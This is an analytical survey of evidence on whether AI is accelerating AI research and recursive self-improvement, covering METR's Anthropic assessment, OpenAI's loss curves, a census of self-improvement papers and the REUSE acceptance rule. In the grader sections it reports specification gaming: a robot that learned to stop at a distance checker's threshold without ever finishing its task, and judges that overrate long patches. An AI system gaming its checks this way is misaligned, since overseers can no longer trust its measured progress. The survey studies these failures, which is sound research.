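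METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got access to Anthropic's internal data and staff to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's main conclusions. Capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for more than half of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

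If AI accounts for just over half of the extra speed, it alone makes research roughly 1.5 times as fast. If coding took 30% of researchers' time, even making it instant would not speed up research that much. In that case, either coding was a larger part of Anthropic's work, or AI had begun to help with other parts, such as planning experiments. At the bottom of METR's range, 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.15, which faster coding could easily explain. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This is fairly likely, but far from certain because METR's range starts so low.

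Much of the case rests on private evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might help its competitors. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

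Some of the public evidence also depends on models that nobody outside the companies could use. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue for one jump, at the model called Mythos, with no other change in the rate. Including recent internal models makes that argument much harder to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. A measure based only on released models could therefore miss an acceleration already under way inside a company.

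The most serious objection is that the acceleration may have a cause other than AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looks at the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI's rate of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused that acceleration, one might expect OpenAI's rate to have doubled again, since OpenAI also has good coding agents, but it has not. Anthropic may instead have benefited from reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

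This is a good argument, and the public data can't rule it out. But METR also saw non-public data, including figures on reinforcement learning and training compute that would distinguish the two explanations, and it still judged that AI was probably the main cause. Readers can't see that data, so they have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement.

Cotra writes in the subtitle of her post that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". According to nostalgebraist, however, progress on the same index was roughly a straight line before and after each break. A steeper straight line means that research moved to a higher speed and stayed there. If the acceleration compounded, the line would keep curving upwards, but a year of sparse, noisy results is too little to show whether it does.

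### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's evidence comes from pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. The loss measures how badly a model at this stage predicts text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)

where N is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to this number, so researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity". In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had held out of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that this would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures more urgent.

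*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct token was growing by about 2% a year and is now growing by about 17%. Ordinary scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger multiple of computing power than the last.

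This doesn't show that research is going seven times faster, because the loss depends on computing power and data as well as ideas, and the steep line covers less than a year of models. OpenAI's post "Perplexity and Intelligence" (November 2026) says that AI could bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, which suggests the company doesn't believe such advances caused the drop in 2026.

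gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had trouble scaling up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas that had piled up in the meantime, and used computing power that it had not been able to put to good use before. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that other explanations have to beat it.

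A backlog is consistent with the numbers. If the loss had fallen steadily from GPT-3.5 to November 2026 and reached the same value, it would have fallen by 0.04 to 0.05 a year, about double the rate before the break. So the backlog would have to contain roughly half of OpenAI's progress over the early period, which is a lot but not absurd for a company that was stuck for two years. A backlog runs out, so if this explanation is right, the loss should soon start to fall more slowly. If it keeps falling at 0.156 a year through 2027, AI assistance will look much more likely.

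OpenAI's models have not improved as suddenly on broader measures as they have on loss. The ECI and a second index, the MCI, show no matching break. METR researchers suggested a reason in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises. Models differ in how much they benefit from reasoning at greater length. Measuring the loss involves no such reasoning, so a model can get much better at prediction without an equal gain on tests that allow it to reason. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

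Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out a related weakness, which is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. This matters a great deal for self-improvement because training on checked answers, self-written tasks and feedback from failed attempts usually happens after pre-training. A company could make large gains from all three while its loss stayed the same. Kaplan still published Anthropic's loss curve. Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

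### Measures that are missing

| Company | Measure | Change | Who assessed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Overall judgement of research pace, October 2026 | No significant end-to-end acceleration | Google |
| Anthropic | Capabilities since October 2025, compared with the previous 19 months | About 2 times as fast (range 1.3 to 3) | METR, with access to internal data |
| OpenAI | Pre-training loss since February 2026, compared with 2022 to early 2026 | Falling 7.1 times as fast | METR, from data that OpenAI published |

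These results can't be used to rank the companies, because a model's loss and its score on an index have different units, and OpenAI looks very different depending on which is used. Google may be getting less out of AI than Anthropic, or it may be using a stricter definition of "significant". Google's next finding would be much easier to interpret if its threshold included a number, like the factor of two in Anthropic's.

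It is even harder to tell whether AI is speeding up research at Microsoft and Apple. Mustafa Suleyman has said that Microsoft is aiming for recursive self-improvement, but he gave no rate of progress. The papers from both companies in earlier sections compare a model before and after some kind of training. Apple's 12.9-point gain on a coding benchmark is useful evidence about self-distillation, but it doesn't show whether the company now takes less time to produce its next model.

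An accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up research would start with data on how researchers spend their time. Amdahl's law, which relates the overall speedup to the share of the work that is sped up, is of little use if that share is a guess. The estimate would also need the amount of computing power used for each improvement, including the many small experiments that come before a large training run. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a lab's progress came from better ideas or more chips.

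The cause would still be in doubt, because AI assistance, spending and new training methods have all grown together. To separate them, a company could give similar teams the same starting model, the same chips and the same number of weeks, and randomly assign each team either the newest model or last year's as an assistant. Comparing how much the teams improve the starting model would be a swap test for a whole laboratory, with people as part of the improver. A third group working without AI would show how much of the total improvement comes from AI. The experiment would keep good researchers on old tools for weeks, but a company could run it on small models first. Google already has the older Geminis and enough engineers to fill the teams.

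## How well the published claims are supported

Most of the evidence about research inside the companies is private, but anyone can check a published paper's claims against its experiments. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 114 studies in their October 2026 audit and counted how often the experiments matched the claims.

### The October 2026 census

A search of the preprint archive arXiv found 173 papers with "recursive self-improvement", or a close variant, in the title or abstract, 106 of them posted since the start of September. Of the 173, 114 reported the results of a loop that the researchers had run, in which an AI system helped to produce lasting changes. The rest, including surveys, opinion pieces and designs that nobody had run, were excluded. In 90 of the 114 studies, the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving. The other 24 mentioned the idea only as motivation.

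For each study, an AI assistant answered 30 questions about its claims and experiments and cited the supporting passages. The table gives the main results for the 90 studies.

| Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|
| Some test beyond the tasks used in development | 81 (90%) |
| A test on tasks that played no part in any selection | 54 (60%) |
| Separate test scores across rounds | 39 (43%) |
| A comparison with another method on the same budget | 33 (37%) |
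| At least two reruns of the whole loop, each tested separately | 20 (22%) |
| A control with useless feedback or random choices | 17 (19%) |

In 14 of the 27 studies that account for the difference between 90% and 60%, the researchers also used the test tasks to choose something, such as which version to report. In another five, only part of the main result came from new tasks. The remaining eight papers did not explain how the test tasks related to the loop.

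In 26 of the 90 studies, the researchers claimed that the improver itself had got better. Twenty-three of these studies included a related comparison, and the new process did better in 22. Four of the comparisons were swap tests with identical starting systems and equal budgets. Three more used identical starting systems, but the researchers did not say whether the budgets were equal. Seven compared a loop whose improver could change with one whose improver was fixed, and nine compared something else, such as a changing judge with a fixed one.

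Even the four proper swap tests vary in quality. Two tested STOP and Tan and colleagues' MetaRSI. A third tested Lee and colleagues' MASS, in which the same model does the tasks, judges the results and improves the system. Its scores from model judges rose, but its scores on two benchmarks with executable tests fell slightly, from 37.5 to 35.2 and from 62.6 to 61.1. Another study, which did not claim to have produced a better improver, swapped an evolved research agent with a human-designed one, and they scored 0.780 and 0.782. The researchers called this inconclusive, which is fair with three runs of each.

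### How reliable the counts are

To check the AI assistant's answers, a person who had not seen them coded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements. The third reader sided with the person in 174 of them, so the assistant was right on only 81% of items in the sample. Another person separately coded the improver comparisons, but nobody individually checked most of the remaining answers.

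The errors affect some results much more than others. The person and the assistant agreed in 97% of cases about whether a study had tested reruns, but in only 67% about whether the test tasks had been kept out of selection. In the human-checked sample, 45% of the 22 studies that called their systems recursive had a fully separate test, and 14% had tested reruns. The true figure for separate tests may well be below 60%. The finding that few studies tested reruns is more reliable, although the sample is small.

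Searching by label also misses many relevant papers. It found the papers for only a few of the main systems in earlier sections, including STOP. Chen, Zhu and Zheng therefore applied the same questions to 20 established works that another survey had picked as representative, including STaR, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. Nine had a fully separate test and five had tested reruns. Eight included a claim of a better improver, and only STOP had a swap test that met the strict standard. The gaps are therefore not limited to papers that use the label, though 20 hand-picked works are not a representative sample either.

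When an experiment is missing, readers cannot tell whether a system improves, or why. Chen, Zhu and Zheng support this with three mathematical arguments.

### A rising score from useless changes

In a loop whose 99 proposals are all useless, every system is equally good, so if the scoring errors are independent, each score is a random draw. The loop accepts the first proposal if it beats the original's score, which has a chance of 1/2. It accepts the second if it has the highest of three scores, a chance of 1/3, and so on. Adding up these chances gives the average number of accepted changes:

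1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score is the highest of 100 draws. If the errors are normally distributed, it is on average 2.5 standard deviations above a typical draw. The number of accepted changes grows slowly, averaging only 6.5 after 1,000 proposals, so a short list of accepted changes does not show that the loop was selective.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a real loop that can be compared with this calculation. It made 80 new agents and scored them on 50 Polyglot tasks, starting from a success rate of 14%. If the scoring errors were independent, the best of 80 useless changes would appear to gain about 12 points. The actual score rose by 24 points on those tasks and by 16.5 on the full benchmark, so the 50 tasks exaggerated the gain by about 7.5 points. An exaggeration of less than 12 points is expected, because every agent faced the same tasks and their errors were therefore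 partly shared. Most of the improvement was real, but the score on the 50 tasks alone could not have shown this.

In some loops, the gains on search tasks are far more inflated. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a later system for evolving coding agents, raised its agent's accuracy on the 60 search tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the same agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other software benchmarks. Those benchmarks are harder, which may explain part of the difference.

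### A test that shares the judge's bias

New tasks do not help if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the judge that guided the loop. Let b be the judge's bias, meaning how many points too many it gives a system, and let λ be the share of that bias that the final grader also has. Then, on average,

measured gain − true gain = λ × (b for the final system − b for the initial system)

Suppose a judge overrates long patches, giving the initial agent 2 points too many and the final agent 12 too many. If the same judge grades the final test, the test overstates the gain by 10 points (λ = 1, where λ is the share of the judge's bias that the final grader has). If the final grader has half the bias, the test overstates the gain by 5 points. A grader with none of the bias measures the gain correctly on average.

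Choosing a grader from a different company does not guarantee a low λ, because models from different companies can share a bias toward long or confident answers. Estimating λ requires comparing the grader with something more trustworthy, such as executable tests or expert ratings. A simpler precaution is to report results with and without any grader that took part in the search. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's best mathematical prover narrowly beat a human-designed system when the panel included the Red Queen system's own grader. Without that grader, the prover scored 4.03 out of 7 and the human-designed system scored 4.08.

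Graders written in ordinary code can have the same problem. In a robotics project, Wang's system kept a new skill only if it passed several tests, including a separate task. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed its target task. The code that checked whether it had reached an object accepted any position within a certain distance, and the robot had learned to stop exactly at that distance.

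### A better improver or an easier start

Chen, Zhu and Zheng prove that if each system always comes with the same improver, no number of ordinary runs can show whether the improver got better. This is because researchers see only the first and last columns of the table, so both rows fit the same observations.

| Possible explanation | Early improver, early system (seen) | Late improver, early system | Early improver, late system | Late improver, late system (seen) |
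|---|---|---|---|---|
| The late system is easier to improve | +10 points | +10 points | +80 points | +80 points |
| The late improver is also better | +10 points | +60 points | +30 points | +80 points |

A swap test fills in one of the missing columns.

Conversely, an improver could still be getting better while the loop's gains shrink, because gains often shrink as a system nears a perfect score. Random variation between runs can sometimes pair different improvers with the same system, which would give researchers some of the missing information, but relying on this would be unwise because a deliberate test is much more direct.

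### The REUSE rule

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical rule called REUSE, which guards against accepting useless changes when a self-improvement loop uses one fixed test set many times. Repeated use is risky because of the number of attempts, and also because an improver that sees its test scores can tailor its next proposal to those particular tasks. Ordinary corrections for repeated testing assume no such tailoring.

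1. The improver proposes up to K new versions, using separate development tasks.
2. A program runs each version and the current system on the fixed test set, and finds the tasks on which exactly one of the two succeeds.
3. If there are M such tasks and the new version won W of them, the program calculates the chance of getting at least W heads in M fair coin tosses.
4. The version passes if this chance is below a threshold. If several pass, the one with the largest measured gain becomes the current system.
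5. The improver learns only which version the program accepted, if any. It never sees a score.

The last step makes the guarantee possible. The test tasks can influence the improver only through the accept-or-reject decisions, and there is a limited number of ways those decisions could have gone. REUSE divides a total error allowance α among all of them. In round t, with c changes already accepted, each comparison gets

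δ = α / [ t(t + 1) × (c + 1)(c + 2) × C(t − 1, c) × K^(c + 1) ]

where C(t − 1, c) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had an accepted change. All these allowances add up to no more than α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement on tasks of that kind. REUSE spends part of δ on the coin-toss test and the rest on estimating the minimum size of the improvement.

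The threshold becomes extremely strict in long runs. With eight proposals per round and half of δ allocated to the test, if the two systems differ on 40 tasks in the first round, the new version must win at least 31. By round 100, after three accepted changes, the new version would need at least 53 wins without a loss, so even winning all 40 would not be enough.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a program that predicts which kind of forest grows on a piece of land. A small language model proposed changes to the program for 200 rounds, and they repeated the experiment 30 times. They measured true improvement on 50,000 examples that no rule had used. The table gives the results when the test set had 2,000 examples.

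| Rule for accepting a change | True improvement | Changes accepted per run | Accepted changes that did not help, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best new version, if its score is higher | 7.04 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Evolutionary pool of high scorers | 6.72 points | 14.3 | 89 |
| Imitation of the Darwin Gödel Machine | 3.89 points | 6.4 | 34 |
| Error allowance split equally among all tests | 2.35 points | 1.3 | 0 |
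| REUSE | 7.02 points | 3.2 | 0 |

REUSE accepted no useless changes, but it did not produce a better program than selecting by highest score did. The useless changes accepted by that simpler method did little harm here, so the benefit of REUSE was a reliable record of which changes had helped. This benefit matters more when keeping each change takes a lot of resources, or when researchers want to claim that every step was an improvement.

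REUSE's large lead over the equal split is also hard to explain from the formula, because with eight proposals per round, REUSE has the stricter threshold once it has accepted a single change. The lead may have arisen because the improver screened its proposals on the development data and submitted only the best. The rule allows this, and it makes the threshold much easier to meet.

The experiment covers only one simple task, with thousands of test examples. The human-filtered version of SWE-bench has only 500 tasks, so a coding agent would have to make large gains before REUSE accepted them. The rule also assumes that the grader is accurate. If the grader overrates long patches, REUSE could accept longer patches as improvements even when they are no better.

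### Ten systems compared

The next table applies the same standards to ten of the main systems. Most entries for STaR, STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine, Hyperagents and AlphaEvolve follow the census's codes. The other entries are based on the experiments in the systems' own papers. "Partly" means the researchers also used some of the test tasks to make choices, or that only some of the results came from new tasks.

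| System | What changes | What judges it | Held-out test | Reruns of the loop | Improver comparison | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Weights | Known answers | Partly | None reported | None | Better final system |
| ReST-EM | Weights | Known answers, code tests | Yes | None | Data from original and improved models, one run each | Better final system |
| rStar-Math | Weights of a solver and a scorer | Known answers, running code, the scorer | Yes | None reported | None | Gains accumulate |
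| Apple's self-distillation | Weights | Nothing during training | Partly | None; one round on each of six models | None | Better final system |
| STOP | The improver's code | Score on puzzles | Yes | Five | Swap test | Better improver |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Benchmark tests | Partly | Three, scored on search tasks | Changing and fixed improver, unequal cost | Better final system |
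| Hyperagents | The agent's code, including its improver | Benchmark scores | Yes | Five | Swap test on one new task | Better improver |
| AlphaEvolve | Other programs, and its own instructions | A scoring program | Partly | None for the main results | With and without evolving instructions | Better final programs |
| R&D-Agent | Programs for Kaggle tasks | Validation score | Yes | Three | None | Gains recur, in Kaggle programs |
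| ASI-Arch | Network designs | Prediction error, benchmarks, a model judge | Partly | None reported | None | Slightly better designs |

The entry for Hyperagents counts its transfer experiment as a strict swap test because the researchers moved the meta-agent by itself in one comparison. The census did not count it because they had also moved the meta-agent and task agent together. Neither swap test is ideal, since Hyperagents had a weak baseline and STOP's improver came from one of the more successful runs.

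In both cases the model stayed fixed and only a short program changed. This is partly because testing two versions of a small improver takes some calls to a language model, while testing two versions of a training procedure requires training models repeatedly. The published evidence for better improvers therefore comes from the kind of self-improvement that is easiest to test, which may not be the kind with the most potential.

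Google's claims about what AlphaEvolve produced are better supported than the census code suggests, and the support is good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mark it down because its main results use the same score that guided the search. This hardly matters for many of the mathematical results, because a lucky score cannot make a faulty method for multiplying two matrices in 48 steps work. Google also tested two of the software results on data that the search had not used. But no experiment shows AlphaEvolve itself getting better at finding algorithms. The evidence for ReST-EM is more modest, as later rounds added little in mathematics and made programming performance worse.

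Microsoft's researchers contributed to some of the strongest results and some of the least recursive ones. They helped build STOP, and rStar-Math shows gains over four rounds on fixed tests, although a larger model supplied the data for the first round. R&D-Agent was the most thoroughly repeated of their systems, but it improves its solution to a Kaggle problem without changing itself.

Apple's researchers make the most modest claim, and their evidence supports it. They say that one round of self-distillation improves code generation, and all six models improved, including on a set of problems that was not used to choose the settings. The university groups' claims vary most in how well they are supported. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is useful but not decisive. ASI-Arch's "scaling law for scientific discovery" rests on a count of designs from a single search,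 which is far too little to support the claim.

There is no evidence of compounding in any of the ten systems, but the table cannot rule it out because nobody ran the repeated swap tests that would show it.

### Where other surveys judge the evidence differently

Chen, Wang and Qu are much more impressed by AlphaEvolve, calling it "the clearest existing example of AI output compounding into AI development". The two groups ask different questions. Chen, Wang and Qu's survey ranks systems by how reliably their output is checked, with formal proofs at the top, then running code, then model judges, and a model's own confidence at the bottom. AlphaEvolve does very well by that standard, and its code went into Google's systems. But "compounding" is the wrong word for its 1% saving in training time, because nobody has shown that this saving leads to another.

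The ranking is still useful. Chen, Wang and Qu argue that systems with more reliable checkers have shown stronger self-improvement, though they describe this as a pattern they noticed rather than a measured law. They cite an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and rewrote their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each rewrite fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round restored progress. Apple's self-distillation is an exception, since it produced a substantial gain without a checker.

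In the census, studies where code or known answers could settle correctness were no more likely to have a fully separate test than studies where people or models had to judge. The share was 60% in both groups. Reruns were somewhat more common with checkable answers, at 25% compared with 16%.

The two groups also interpret the A-Evolve-Training project in opposite ways. Its system ran the entire post-training of a model with 30 billion weights for several weeks without human involvement, and came eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard. Partway through, its development score kept reaching new highs while its leaderboard score stayed the same. The system detected this and changed its search. Chen, Wang and Qu see this as the first sign that a loop can recover from its own misleading score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng list it among the cases where development gains did not carry over, and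 point out that its developers do not present it as recursive self-improvement.

The more cautious reading is better supported. The system could detect the problem only because it had an outside leaderboard to compare with, so it did not correct itself without outside information. It also used the leaderboard to guide its search, so its final rank is a development score.

Other surveys from 2026 are closer to the census. Liu, Feng and colleagues place STaR and rStar-Math in the second of seven stages toward recursive self-improvement, because both train a better model without improving the training method. Microsoft's *Agentic Evolution* emphasizes whether the feedback stays reliable as the system changes, which a single test at the end cannot show.

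*AI4AI Survey* (2026), which covers hundreds of studies, similarly concludes that evidence for lasting and compounding gains "remains limited". It describes a "composition gap" in which systems do well at planning, coding or running experiments, but rarely combine these into a reliable process for improving AI. It also finds that people still largely set the goals and decide what counts as progress. A swap test would not detect this dependence, because the people who run it choose the starting system, the budget and the final test.
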